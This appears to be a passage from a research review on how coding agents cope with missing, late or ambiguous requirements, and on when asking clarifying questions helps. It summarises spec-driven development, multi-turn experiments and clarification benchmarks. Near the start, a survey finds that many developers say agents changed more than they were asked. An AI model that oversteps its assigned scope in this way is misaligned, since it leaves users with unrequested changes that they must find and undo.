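Reviewing the code also doesn't cover requirements about how the agent should do its work. Among the careful reviewers, 61 percent often approved at least one kind of agent action, such as running commands or reading sensitive files, without looking closely.

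The survey also asked why developers step in while the agent is working. The most common reason, given by 65 percent, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51 percent said it had changed more than they asked. When asked where an agent should pause, 57 percent chose ambiguous instructions. The share was 66 percent among those who had stepped in over misunderstandings and 40 percent among the rest. This suggests that developers want to be asked about problems they have already run into, though it doesn't show that they could answer the questions.

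### Writing a detailed specification first

Some developers use spec-driven development, in which a developer and an agent first write a document describing the intended behavior and the agent then builds from it. This is the opposite of sending a short prompt and correcting the result. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built tools for it. They also analyzed 99 relevant Reddit posts and comments and the specifications in 266 active public repositories.

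Most practitioners wrote specifications only for some tasks, mainly large new features. They skipped them for small changes, bug fixes, one-off scripts and prototypes, and one said an urgent fix to a live system left no time for them. An estimated 82 percent of the specifications in the repositories described new features. This fits the economic explanation of why people leave requirements out.

But agents drafted most of the specifications, and most of the interviewees who used other people's tools or their own private workflows read the drafts only in part or had another agent review them. A long specification can therefore contain requirements that the user never chose. Other practitioners used the draft to find out what they wanted. One read it asking "is that what I want?", and some with only a vague idea built a prototype first. Their intentions still kept developing during implementation,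 so some requirements emerged after the specification was written.

*From Requirements to Code* (2025), based on interviews with 18 practitioners at 14 companies, found that their existing requirements documents are usually too abstract to give to a model directly. Developers first have to split them into programming tasks and add design decisions.

Most of the practitioners Agarwal and colleagues interviewed said that specifications made agents more reliable, but they couldn't separate this effect from improvements in the models. One team on Reddit reported that working from specifications took two to three times as many tokens and about twice as long as prompting directly. After months of use, the team wrote, "We couldn't prove it improved the code".

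*How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (Onagh and Nayebi, 2026) reports a controlled experiment that found a large benefit from explicit specification on small tasks. In the experiment, 72 people who had studied requirements engineering used ChatGPT-4o to write one of two Python functions. One function suggested meeting times, and the other checked whether resources could cover a set of requests. A third of the participants could start prompting immediately. Another third first filled in a simple template covering the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. The rest used a longer template that also asked for conditions that must always hold, forbidden behavior, edge cases and rules for breaking ties.

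The simple template reduced failures on the hidden tests by only 8.7 percent, while the longer one reduced them by 47.2 percent. Participants who didn't have to spell out such conditions overestimated how correct their code was by about 23 percentage points, while those with the longer template judged theirs more cautiously.

Part of the gain may come from the match between the longer template and the tests, which had categories for edge cases, tie-breaking and conditions that must always hold. The template pointed participants toward what the researchers would check, but it didn't give them the answers. The meeting task, for example, mentioned "typical working hours" without specifying them. Participants apparently worked out many suitable rules before seeing any code, which supports Berry and Wing's suggestion that careful thought can partly replace a prototype. But specifying two short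 functions is much easier than specifying a page whose layout the user has to see, and the participants used a chatbot rather than a coding agent.

Specifications had a more mixed effect when the requirements changed. The researchers later added a rule to each task, such as a ban on Friday meetings starting after 15:00. Programs written with detailed specifications were then more likely to lose behavior that had worked before, but each affected program lost less of it.

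Agarwal and colleagues suggest that specifications may help mainly because developers think through their goals before handing over the work. They propose comparing three groups on the same tasks: one that writes a specification and gives it to the agent, one that writes a specification but withholds it, and one that writes none. If the first two groups did equally well and beat the third, the benefit would come from the thinking rather than the document.

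## Experiments on when requirements arrive

Kim and colleagues deleted requirements from requests, which shows what happens when the agent never gets them. In real sessions, users often supply missing requirements later. Other experiments therefore vary only when the agent receives the requirements. In some runs the agent gets them all in the first message, and in others it gets them over several turns. The agent has the same information by the end either way, so any difference in the final code comes from the process of refinement, in which the agent may build on a wrong guess, redo finished work or lose track of an earlier instruction.

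Researchers can only put a requirement in the first message if they already know it, so these experiments only cover requirements that the user already has but hasn't stated. If a user forms some requirements only after seeing a result, the score for the complete first message shows what someone who knew them all from the start could have achieved.

### Cutting one instruction into pieces

The best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025), tested chat models rather than coding agents. It used 600 complete instructions from existing tests, for tasks that included writing Python functions, querying databases and solving arithmetic problems. A language model proposed how to split each instruction into "shards", and the researchers checked and edited the result. The first shard gives the overall aim, and each later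 one adds a detail. One arithmetic problem opens with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" Later shards add that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, that two melt every 15 minutes and that he wants 60.

A simulated user revealed at most one shard of the instructions per turn until the model answered correctly or the shards ran out. The 15 models scored 39 percent lower on average in these conversations than when they received the original instructions all at once, even though they could try several answers in the conversations and only one with the original instructions.

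Laban and colleagues also put all the shards into one message, to check whether the cutting had lost information. Scores in that version averaged 95.1 percent of the originals, so most of the fall came from spreading the shards over several turns. Rewording mattered somewhat more for the Python tasks. Averaging the published scores of the 15 models gives these results:

| How the model received the Python task | Average score |
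|---|---|
| Original instruction | 72.1% |
| All shards in one message | 65.6% |
| One shard per turn | 50.6% |

About 6.5 points of the fall come from rewording and 15 from late arrival.

Models became much less consistent when the shards of an instruction arrived one at a time. Laban and colleagues ran every task ten times with each model. A model's score near the top of its ten runs fell by only 16 percent on average, but the gap between its good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. Models tended to give a complete answer too early, filling the gaps with assumptions, and to keep building on that answer after the user supplied the missing details. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, cutting an instruction into two shards was enough to make the models less consistent.

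Repeating all the requirements helped only partly. On four of the six kinds of task, GPT-4o scored 59.1 percent when the user gave one piece of the instruction per turn, 76.6 percent when the user also restated everything at the end, and 93.0 percent with the original instruction. The earlier turns still hurt the model's answer even when the final turn contained every requirement.

The models in this experiment date from early 2025 or before. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, write that frontier models still do worse when details arrive over several turns, but show that training can remove most of the loss. They trained small models, without a stronger model as teacher, to respond to a gradual conversation as they would to the complete instruction. The trained models reached 92 to 100 percent of their single-turn performance. This fits the argument of Liu, Zhu and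 colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, that the models can do the tasks but misjudge what the user means.

Coding agents have a further advantage over these chat models, because they can reread files and run tests after each message.

### Splitting repository tasks into three messages

Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, tested whether newer models do worse as coding agents when a task arrives in parts. They began with 4,782 sessions from JetBrains code editors, containing about 14,000 user messages. Of these sessions, 50.9 percent had a single user message, a third had at least three, and the 90th percentile was eight. First messages averaged 30.7 words, and later ones 16 to 19.

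A language model sorted the messages into 16 kinds of task. Bug fixes made up 25.9 percent and new features 18.9 percent, whereas the two together make up 93.8 percent of SWE-Bench Pro. In sessions with at least three messages, users often switched between kinds of task. A session might open with a feature request, then move to a question about existing behavior, some planning and a review. General programming questions made up 9.7 percent of the messages in these sessions, and requests to explain the project's code made up 6.1 percent.

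These percentages are approximate because the three language models that labeled the messages agreed about 76 percent of the time, and Slinko and colleagues had no human labels to check theirs against. The mix also depends on the product. When Slinko and colleagues applied the same method to three public collections, planning was more common in SpecStory, and requests to run commands were especially common in DataClaw and SWE-chat. They conclude that benchmark designers should name the users their benchmark imitates, because no single mix of messages is realistic for everyone.

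They propose a score for how closely a benchmark matches a chosen group of users:

TFAS = 100 × (S_L × S_T × S_R)^(1/3)

The three components compare session lengths, kinds of task and the transitions between kinds. Each is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, so it is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. Ordinary SWE-Bench Pro scores 0 against the longer JetBrains sessions, since none of its tasks has three messages. Splitting each task into three messages raises the score to 59.6, and adding questions about the code raises it to 77.8. The score doesn't measure whether the messages contain what a real user would say.

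A language model split each of 700 SWE-Bench Pro tasks into three messages. It had to keep every requirement, add none, and give the agent something to act on in each message. Four models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.7 Flash, attempted both the complete and split versions of every task three times each.

Splitting the tasks roughly doubled the cost of running the agents. The resolve rate rose for some models and fell for others, by about as much as it varied between repeated runs. Slinko and colleagues didn't test for significance, so they may have missed a small effect, but a fall as large as the one Laban and colleagues measured would have been obvious with 700 tasks.

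The results may differ partly because of how the researchers split the tasks. The first shard alone doesn't give enough information to work out when Jay will be ready, so any early answer is a guess. In the JetBrains experiment, the first message asks for work that the agent can do, and later messages add to it. Those messages also stay the same whatever the agent does. SWE-INTERACT, where the simulated user reacts to the agent's work, found a larger drop. The models and their tools also differ between the experiments, so none of these comparisons isolates the cause.

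### When gradual requests work better

Agents can even do better when the requirements arrive gradually. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces FeatureLoop, a benchmark of 61 tasks from 34 repositories. Each task develops one feature in two to eight stages. For example, in a task for the drawing program Excalidraw, the user first gets a menu that creates connected shapes, then asks for the connecting lines to reroute when someone drags a shape.

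Twelve models attempted every task in Claude Code under three conditions. In the first, the agent received all the requirements at once and had a single session to meet them. In the second, it received them in stages, without bug reports. The third added reports of failures in what the user had already requested, and allowed up to two rounds of correction per stage. All three conditions used the same final tests, which also checked that the program's original features still worked.

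| Model | Everything at once | Gradual requests | Gradual requests with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.0% | 68.9% | 72.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 37.7% | 57.4% | 70.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 27.9% | 37.7% | 63.9% |
| Hy3 | 21.3% | 32.8% | 36.1% |
| All 12 models | 40.3% | 51.6% | 64.1% |

All 12 models completed more tasks when requirements arrived gradually than when they arrived all at once. But each new request also gives the agent another turn to read the code, edit it and run tests, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that users should hold requirements back. An agent given the full list might do just as well if the user followed up the same number of times with "check your work against the list", but the experiment didn't test this.

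The order of the requests probably helped too. Feng and colleagues worked out which requirements depend on which, and the simulated user makes requests in that order. The simulated user also only adds requirements and never asks the agent to undo something. A real user might ask for the connecting lines first and then decide to have no lines at all.

The further gain from corrections reflects extra information rather than timing. Failure reports list the checks that the agent's code doesn't pass, which the agent isn't told in the other two conditions. Even with these reports, the agent got everything right within two corrections in only 15.4 percent of the stages that failed after its first attempt. About a fifth of successful repairs to one requirement left another unmet, and 11.4 percent of requirements that had once worked failed a later check.

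Feng and colleagues also examined whether an agent could have anticipated the later requests. Of 147 groups of later requirements, 85 depended on new information from the user or on a discovery that wasn't available earlier. Another 42 followed a direction that earlier messages had suggested, but those messages specified the exact behavior in only 16 cases. A more perceptive agent could therefore save the user some messages, but most of these requirements would still have to come from the user.

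### How much code late requirements overturn

In FeatureLoop, the requirements are designed to fit together. *Requirements After the First Edit* (Jiang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens to existing code in real sessions. According to *The 2× Rework Tax* (2026), a summary of the paper, the researchers started with 5,851 sessions from Baumann and colleagues' SWE-chat collection. They kept the 3,553 in which they could replay the agent's edits and reconstruct the files at the point when a new requirement arrived.

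Jiang and colleagues used two language models to identify requirements that users added after the agent had started editing. They compared each one with up to three points in the same session where no new requirement had arrived, counting how many lines of the agent's earlier code the next five edits deleted or replaced. The average was 57.5 lines after a new requirement and 29.4 after the comparison points, a ratio of 1.96 (95 percent confidence interval 1.31 to 2.82). Most of the code had seemed settled, since 74 percent of the lines had survived at least three earlier edits.

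The line counts are too high because the method can mistake moving or reformatting a file for deletion. In a validation sample, only 40 percent of the lines it flagged were flagged correctly. But a stricter count that ignored moved and reindented lines gave an even higher ratio, 2.28. Matching the comparison points more closely lowered the ratio to 1.66, with an interval of 0.97 to 2.71. That interval includes 1, so this analysis gives weaker evidence of a difference.

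A ratio of two also doesn't mean that stating the requirement earlier would have halved the rework. Users who ask for a change usually want code changed, and the comparison points are by definition moments when nobody had asked for a change. To measure the effect of delay, we need to run the same task with the requirement stated at the start.

Jiang and colleagues compared giving agents a constraint at the start with giving it in a second round, using 25 tasks and two models. In the second round, agents that got the constraint late reworked 9.3 lines, compared with 0.1 for those that already had it. This difference is almost inevitable, because the agents that got the constraint early had little left to do. The total over both rounds is more informative, and for GPT-5.6 Sol it was 4.4 lines lower when the constraint came late. *The 2× Rework Tax* attributes this to the agent doing more than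 necessary when it had the constraint from the start.

Final correctness was 95.0 percent when the constraint came early and 92.9 percent when it came late. With 25 tasks, a difference of about two points is weak evidence that the delay made the finished code worse. In this experiment, giving the constraint late mostly moved work from the first round to the second.

Warning the agent that another constraint was coming didn't help measurably. Rework differed by 0.16 lines between agents with and without the warning, with a confidence interval from −0.56 to 1.06. A saving of much more than one line is therefore unlikely, though the changes were small to begin with. A warning of this kind doesn't identify which part of the program will change, so the agent has little to prepare for.

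The study can't show how many late requirements users already had in mind but hadn't stated, and how many they hadn't yet formed. Of the late requirements whose trigger was clear enough to label, 82.1 percent came from a user preference, 16.0 percent from a reaction to the implementation and 1.9 percent from outside events. *The 2× Rework Tax* infers that users could have stated the 82.1 percent at the start. Pipeline Mag's *Requirements After the First Edit Cost Coding Agents Double* (2026), an AI-generated article about the same study, describes the late requirements as ones that nobody could have written down yet. Neither conclusion follows from the labels, because a user could have formed a preference before or after making the request.

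Jiang and colleagues found late requirements of this kind in only 18 to 22 percent of sessions that started clean. Lu and colleagues found requirements supported by later messages in 87.6 percent of tasks. This figure is much higher partly because it includes messages sent before the agent had edited anything.

Nearly half of the late requirements narrowed what the agent could do, and about a third added something new. Another 19 percent removed or replaced an earlier requirement. The JetBrains and FeatureLoop experiments leave out this last kind, which seems the most likely to make earlier work useless.

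### Requirements spread over a long history

In a project that lasts for months, an agent also has to work out which of the user's old requirements still apply. *Take It From Here* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having agents take over projects partway through. For each of 37 requests from seven projects, the agent received the project files, the new request and the earlier conversation, which averaged 187 messages. The result counted as complete only if the project still built, the requested change worked and earlier constraints still held.

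Six combinations of model and harness attempted each request once under each condition, making 222 runs per condition:

| What the agent received with the project | Complete successes |
|---|---|
| The full conversation | 11 (4.95%) |
| Only the relevant messages, about nine on average | 6 (2.70%) |
| A correct list of the requirements after the request | 18 (8.11%) |

Agents given the correct requirements succeeded in only seven more runs than agents given the full conversation, so difficulty in recovering requirements from the history can't explain most of the failures. Results for the full and filtered conversations differed by only five runs, which is no reason to prefer long histories.

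With the correct list, 96 percent of runs passed the build check and 91 percent kept the earlier constraints, but only 9 percent passed the test of the requested change. The first two figures are less impressive than they look because Wang and colleagues chose projects that already passed both checks, so an agent that changed nothing would have scored 100 percent. The 9 percent figure could mean that the work was very hard, or that the tests demanded details missing from the list, which contained only short summaries and the settings for each requirement.

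In a separate test, agents did have serious trouble with the conversation history. After a new request, they had to write out the complete requirements without working on the project. None of the six combinations got a single list fully right across 312 requests that contained enough information. One wrong setting was enough to fail, so a failed list could still be useful. In one case, the agent correctly recovered a constraint from the conversation but dropped it while adding the new request.

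Shorter histories can also affect individual runs without changing the average. *SpecPath* (2026) tested 14 agent configurations on five tasks. For each task, the agent received the same final specification either directly or through a series of revisions. Average accuracy was nearly the same either way. But in 35 of 100 sets of runs where the agent succeeded with the direct version, it failed with at least one of the equivalent histories.

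Some of those failures would happen by chance. An agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time, regardless of how the specification arrives, will fail at least one of four histories in 34 percent of cases (1 − 0.9⁴). The 35 failures therefore show that a single success is poor evidence of reliability, but the count alone doesn't show how much the history contributed.

### Tokens, waiting and leftover code

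For recent coding agents, the most consistent drawback of splitting up a request is a higher computing bill. Whether a doubled bill matters depends on how long the user would have needed to write the complete request. Suppose a task costs $1 when the user sends everything at once, and the user's time is worth $60 an hour. If splitting the request doubles the bill, the extra dollar equals one minute of the user's time. A user who needs ten minutes to write out every requirement would save money by splitting the request, provided that the later messages take less than nine minutes to write and the code turns out equally well.

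Reviewing the agent's work can easily take longer than that. In FeatureLoop's third condition, the simulated user sent an average of 2.3 later requests and 2.4 corrections per task. A person who spent five minutes checking the program before each message would need about 23 minutes. FeatureLoop's automatic checks also detect failures that a person could overlook, so a real user would send fewer corrections and accept more broken code.

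The effect on code quality is harder to judge from these experiments, because they mostly measure whether tests pass or how many lines change. Suppose a user rejects an agent's first design. One agent deletes it and writes a clean replacement, while another leaves it in place and adds a special case. Both may pass the same tests, and the first agent does more rework by Jiang and colleagues' measure, but the second leaves the next developer more code to read and maintain.

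## Experiments on whether agents ask and whether asking helps

In the experiments on late requirements, the user volunteers each new detail. An agent that noticed details were missing could get some of them sooner by asking, but Claude Code asks a clarifying question in only about 3 percent of turns in SWE-chat. To find out whether agents should ask more, researchers remove information from a task, give that information to a simulated user and let the agent ask for it.

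### When a question is worth the interruption

An agent that notices a gap in a request can guess, ask, show a draft or search the repository. Searching takes computing time but none of the user's attention, so it usually makes sense to search before asking. A question takes some attention immediately, while a wrong guess may take more later. Reviewing a draft usually takes longer than answering a question.

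A question is worth asking when the rework it is likely to save exceeds the cost of interrupting the user:

a(1 − p)L > c.

Here *p* is the probability that the agent's guess would be right, and *a* is the probability that the user can give the right answer. *L* is the average time the user would lose to a wrong guess, and *c* is the time the question takes, including the time the user needs to get back to other work.

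The bare "60" in the `:later` example can be worked through with invented numbers. Before reading the code, the agent considers seconds and milliseconds equally likely, so *p* is 0.5. A wrong guess wastes 10 minutes of the user's time, the user has an answer 80 percent of the time, and the interruption takes 2 minutes. The expected saving from asking is 0.8 × 0.5 × 10 = 4 minutes, which is more than the interruption takes, so the agent should ask. It then reads the old code, which counts in milliseconds, and becomes 90 percent sure that milliseconds is right. The expected saving drops to 0.8 minutes, so the agent guesses milliseconds, which is wrong under the rubric.

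The formula works well only if the agent's estimate of *p* is accurate, and reading more code can make that estimate worse. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues) separates uncertainty about what the user wants from uncertainty about what the model predicts. In this example, the old code makes the agent more confident in its prediction but provides little information about what the user wants now.

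### How much of the loss questions recover

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, gave agents shortened versions of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o wrote the summaries. Its instructions were to convey the general problem but leave out so much that an agent couldn't solve it. The experiment had three conditions:

| Condition | What the agent receives | Whom it can ask |
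|---|---|---|
| Full | The original issue and the developers' discussion of it | Nobody |
| Hidden | The summary | Nobody |
| Interaction | The summary | A simulated user who has the issue, the discussion and the names of the files to change |

The simulated user, also GPT-4o, answered only from this material and otherwise replied that it didn't have the information. Agents in the interaction condition had to ask questions, because they seldom did so voluntarily. Their instructions allowed them to contact the user up to three times.

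The latest version of the paper covers six models from 2024 and 2025. When they could ask questions, all six resolved significantly more issues than with the summary alone, by up to 74 percent in relative terms, but significantly fewer than with the full issue. Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, reached 89 percent of its performance with the full issue. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80 percent, DeepSeek-V2 59 percent and Llama 3.1 70B 54 percent.

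These percentages differ from the share of the loss that asking recovered. Suppose a model resolves 100 issues with full information, 46 with the summaries and 80 after asking. It resolves 74 percent more issues than with the summaries and 80 percent as many as with full information, but asking recovered 34 of the 54 lost issues, or 63 percent.

The loss from underspecification and the gain from asking are both probably larger in this experiment than for ordinary short requests. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that naturally underspecified issues contain more error messages, code snippets and file references than the summaries used in the experiment. The simulated user also knows which files need changing, which many people reporting a bug wouldn't know. Claude Sonnet 3.5 resolved 60 percent of the issues where it obtained this information and 38 percent of the rest. For Claude Sonnet 4,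 the figures were 67 and 61 percent. The groups contain different issues, so the user's answers don't fully explain these differences, but the newer model seems better at finding the files itself.

Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, also used an underspecified variant of SWE-bench Verified but let the agent decide whether to ask. In one setup, a single agent writes the code and watches for gaps. In the other, a separate agent reads the record of the work so far and looks for missing information, while the main agent explores and edits the code. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a blog post about the paper's June revision, gives these resolve rates:

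| Setup | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified issue, no questions | 54.8% | Not given |
| One agent codes and decides when to ask | 61.2% | 61.6% |
| A separate agent looks for gaps | 69.4% | 69.4% |
| Complete issue | 70.4% | 72.8% |

With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the single agent recovered 41 percent of the loss and the pair of agents recovered 94 percent. The pair asked questions on 344 of the 500 tasks and resolved 66 percent of those, compared with about 44 percent for the agent that couldn't ask. On the other 156 tasks, the two had almost the same resolution rates, 76.9 and 77.6 percent. The whole gain therefore came from tasks where the pair asked, and not asking on the others did almost no harm.

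Kimi K2.6 asked on 87 percent of tasks and averaged 8.7 questions, while Claude averaged 3.1 on the tasks where it asked. Both had the same resolve rate, so Kimi's extra questions don't seem to have helped much.

Asking earlier may explain part of the advantage of a separate agent. The single Claude agent asked 44 percent of its questions late in the work, when it had already committed to an approach, while the pair asked 85 percent of theirs in the early and middle stages. But the second agent also examines the task again, and this extra computation could account for some of the gain.

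### Noticing that something is missing

Vijayvargiya and colleagues also tested whether agents can tell a complete issue from a shortened one. Each agent received one or the other at random and could ask questions. The instructions ranged from neutral, telling the agent to ask if anything was unclear, to strong, telling it that its success depended on having every relevant detail.

| Model | Missed gaps, neutral | Needless questions, neutral | Missed gaps, strong | Needless questions, strong |
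|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The missed-gap columns show the share of shortened issues on which the agent asked nothing, and the needless-question columns show the share of complete issues on which it asked something. With strong encouragement, Claude Sonnet 4 correctly chose whether to ask 89 percent of the time. Llama asked about nearly every issue and Qwen asked about none, so both were right about half the time, no better than chance.

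This is a poor result for most of the models, because the summaries looked very different from the complete issues. But the test counted only questions asked in the first three turns, so an agent that read the code first and asked later would be scored as missing the gap. Claude Sonnet 4 tends to work this way, so its true miss rate may be lower.

Some gaps in a request only become visible once the work has started. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) has 300 tasks, half from SWE-Bench Pro and half from a benchmark of database queries. Annotators put three to five "blockers" in each task, which are missing values, ambiguous instructions or contradictions that the agent can't resolve without asking. In one software task, the agent must handle part of a version number "appropriately", which could mean removing it, normalizing it or passing it to other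 code.

Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 11 percent of the blockers when it could read only the descriptions of the database tasks, and about 61 percent when it could also explore the databases. An agent that asks all its questions before it starts work would therefore miss many blockers.

The four models tested solved 67 to 85 percent of the software tasks in at least one of three attempts when they had all the information, but only 1 to 9 percent when they had to ask for it. The latter scores are low partly because an agent must resolve every blocker to pass. Gemini 3.1 Pro found the largest share of blockers in the software tasks, 36 percent. If an agent had an independent 36 percent chance of finding each of four blockers, it would find all four in less than 2 percent of attempts. The share of blockers found is therefore a better guide to how well agents ask than the share of tasks solved.

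Models working without tools on short programming problems also struggle when several details are missing at once. In *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) deleted one to three details from each of 419 problems. When two were missing, even the best model asked about both only 8 percent of the time. Extra reasoning didn't lead Claude Sonnet 4.5 to ask more questions. It averaged 0.29 per problem without extra reasoning and 0.24 with it.

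Models were good at asking about units and decimal places, but poor at asking how to break ties or whether updates happen one at a time or all at once. A missing unit can be spotted by reading the text, but to notice a missing tie-breaking rule, the model has to consider an input in which two records tie.

### Measuring the quality of questions

Most of these benchmarks compare the agent's questions with a list of the information that the researchers removed. Recall is the share of the listed gaps that the agent asks about, and precision is the share of its questions that concern a listed gap. The two usually pull against each other, and F1 combines them:

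F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Trinh and colleagues give the example of an agent that asks 50 questions and finds four of five blockers. Its recall of 80 percent would look excellent on its own, but only 8 percent of its questions are useful, so its F1 is 14.5 percent.

Li, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ClarEval*, measure recall in two ways. Key question coverage is the share of the user's main intentions that the agent's questions address, and missing premises recall is the share of technical details that the agent obtains by the end of the dialogue. Average turns to clarify measures how quickly the agent obtains those details, but it counts only the ones obtained, so an agent that gets one easy detail in its first turn and then stops would have a perfect average of 1. Li and colleagues therefore add a score that combines recall with speed.

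ClarifyCodeBench gives less credit for later questions. A needed question asked in turn *i* earns 1/log₂(*i* + 1) points, which is 1 in the first turn, 0.63 in the second and 0.5 in the third. The turn-discounted key question rate is the agent's total divided by the most it could have earned in the same number of turns.

Suppose a problem has two gaps. An agent that asks a useless question and then asks about both gaps earns 1.13 of a possible 1.63, a score of 0.69. An agent that asks about only one gap and then stops earns 1 of a possible 1, because the formula counts only the turns the agent used. The rate should be reported with recall, because the second agent gets a perfect score despite leaving a gap open.

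These are the best published scores on each measure:

| Benchmark and measure | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| ClarEval, key question coverage over a dialogue | 75.4% | Claude Opus 4.1 |
| ClarEval, missing premises recall | 95.1% | GPT5-Coder |
| ClarifyCodeBench, F1 | 50.5% | Gemini 3.1 Pro with CONTRA |
| ClarifyCodeBench, turn-discounted rate | 45.4% | Gemini 3.1 Pro with CONTRA |
| HiL-Bench, F1 on software tasks | 41.1% | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
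| HiL-Bench, F1 on database tasks | 57.5% | Claude Opus 4.6 |

The high ClarEval figures are for recall alone, on small programming problems with scripted user replies, so they don't contradict the lower scores on the other benchmarks. ClarEval found only a weak correlation (0.32) between how well agents did in a single reply and over a whole dialogue. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* takes this as evidence that coding and clarifying are separate skills, but both scores come from tests of clarifying.

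The best ClarifyCodeBench scores come from CONTRA, the method that keeps a question only if different answers lead to programs that behave differently. Fang and colleagues compared it with simpler methods, averaging over four models:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to ask if anything is unclear | 41.6% | 19.3% | 25.3% |
| Add a separate agent, as in *Ask or Assume?* | 33.0% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
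| Ask when sampled programs disagree | 16.6% | 28.3% | 20.4% |
| CONTRA | 45.4% | 38.0% | 41.2% |

The separate agent helped much less here than in Edwards and Schuster's experiment. These problems have no repository and no long record of work for it to monitor, which may remove much of its advantage.

Coming up with the right questions is only part of the difficulty, because models can often think of a useful question and then fail to pick it out from the others. After CONTRA's filters but before its final selection step, the candidate questions covered 50 percent of the gaps, and only 22 percent of the candidates were needed. The final step, which also limits the agent to five questions, doubled the share of questions that were needed but cut the share of gaps covered to 38 percent.

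ClarifyGPT asks for clarification when sampled programs disagree. Its precision is low because programs can also disagree when one of them has a bug. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) describes the opposite failure, in which a model misreads the request the same way every time, so its programs agree even though the request is underspecified. CONTRA avoids this by deliberately writing programs for two different answers, which takes more computation.

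CONTRA also did better than ordinary harnesses when all used the same small model, Qwen3.8-27B. Its F1 was 19.9 percent, compared with 9.6 percent for Claude Code and 10.6 percent for OpenHands. But precision in all these tests depends on the annotators' list, so a sensible question about something the original problem already left open counts as needless.

Training can teach agents to ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with reinforcement. It received a reward of 0.3 for each question about a blocker, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward for the share of blockers found. Precision, recall and the share of tasks solved all rose. A model trained only on database tasks also asked better questions on software tasks. The size of these gains is uncertain because there were only 30 test tasks of each kind. *Asking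 What Matters* (2026) also uses rewards to train agents to ask better questions about software tasks.

### What agents recover without asking

An agent has less to ask if it is good at searching the code for what a request leaves out. *SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents working alone recover unstated requirements from the issue and the code. Its 163 tasks keep the original issue text. For each task, language models compared the issue with the code that the developers merged and listed the requirements that the issue had left implicit. Two of the researchers then checked every list. The average task had 4.5 such requirements.

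According to one issue, importing a tab-separated file removed spaces at the start and end of fields even when the user had turned trimming off. The issue left out the requirement that comma-separated files keep their existing behavior. An agent could infer this requirement by noticing that both formats share the same importer.

The agents resolved 31.5 percent of the tasks on average. The best combination, Kimi K3 in the OpenCode harness, resolved 49.7 percent. A language model then classified each failed run by the earliest stage at which it went wrong. Failures to recover a requirement made up 24.5 to 46.0 percent of all runs, depending on the model and harness. Planning failures made up 5.5 to 17.8 percent, and coding failures made up 7.4 to 37.4 percent.

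Assigning each failure to its earliest stage makes requirements look more important than the other stages. A run that misses a requirement and also contains a coding error counts only as a requirement failure, although it would still have failed if the agent had recovered the requirement. Asking the user also wouldn't have supplied everything on the lists. Agents were weakest on matters such as code structure and the meaning of data fields, and Codex covered about 42 percent of the points on each. A maintainer might know these things, but a user who reports a problem with an import probably wouldn't.

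### The case against asking

Users can't answer every question. In one Ambig-SWE task, DeepSeek-V2 asked whether existing tests demonstrated the problem, and the simulated user didn't know. It also asked what a class was for, which it could have looked up in the code. The Claude Sonnet models tended to explore the code first and then ask about behavior and specific failures, which users are more likely to know about. Claude Sonnet 4 gained about as much information from 4.0 questions per task as Qwen 3 Coder did from 6.0.

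Better wording doesn't help when the user hasn't yet decided what they want. Like the experiments on late requirements, these benchmarks can't measure that problem. In HiL-Bench, for example, every blocker must have a single correct resolution, so the simulated user can answer every relevant question and *a* in the formula is close to 1. With a real user who is still deciding, *a* may be much lower, and asking will recover less than these experiments suggest.

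A real user may also make up an answer, as users in the TRW project seem to have done with the one-second response time. An agent that had asked them would have recorded a clear requirement and built the wrong system.

Interruptions are easier to reduce. Trail of Bits, a security company, recommends that agents ask one to five questions in the first round, offer multiple-choice answers with a marked default, and prefer questions that rule out whole branches of work. These habits lower *c* and raise *L*. A marked default could also influence the answer, especially if the user has no firm view. Agents also need to understand the reply. Pu and colleagues found that models differed widely in how often they misinterpreted it, as well as in how good their questions were and how often they asked too much.

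An agent can also make a choice itself and leave a record that the user can check. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) proposes recording underspecified choices as runnable checks. In the `:later` example, the agent could add a test to check that "60" means 60 milliseconds. The test would show the user the decision in one line and would fail if a later change reversed it. The paper's benchmark pairs two defensible programs for each task and treats neither as wrong. Most of the other benchmarks grade against hidden tests or a fixed answer, so they penalize a reasonable choice that the user might have accepted.

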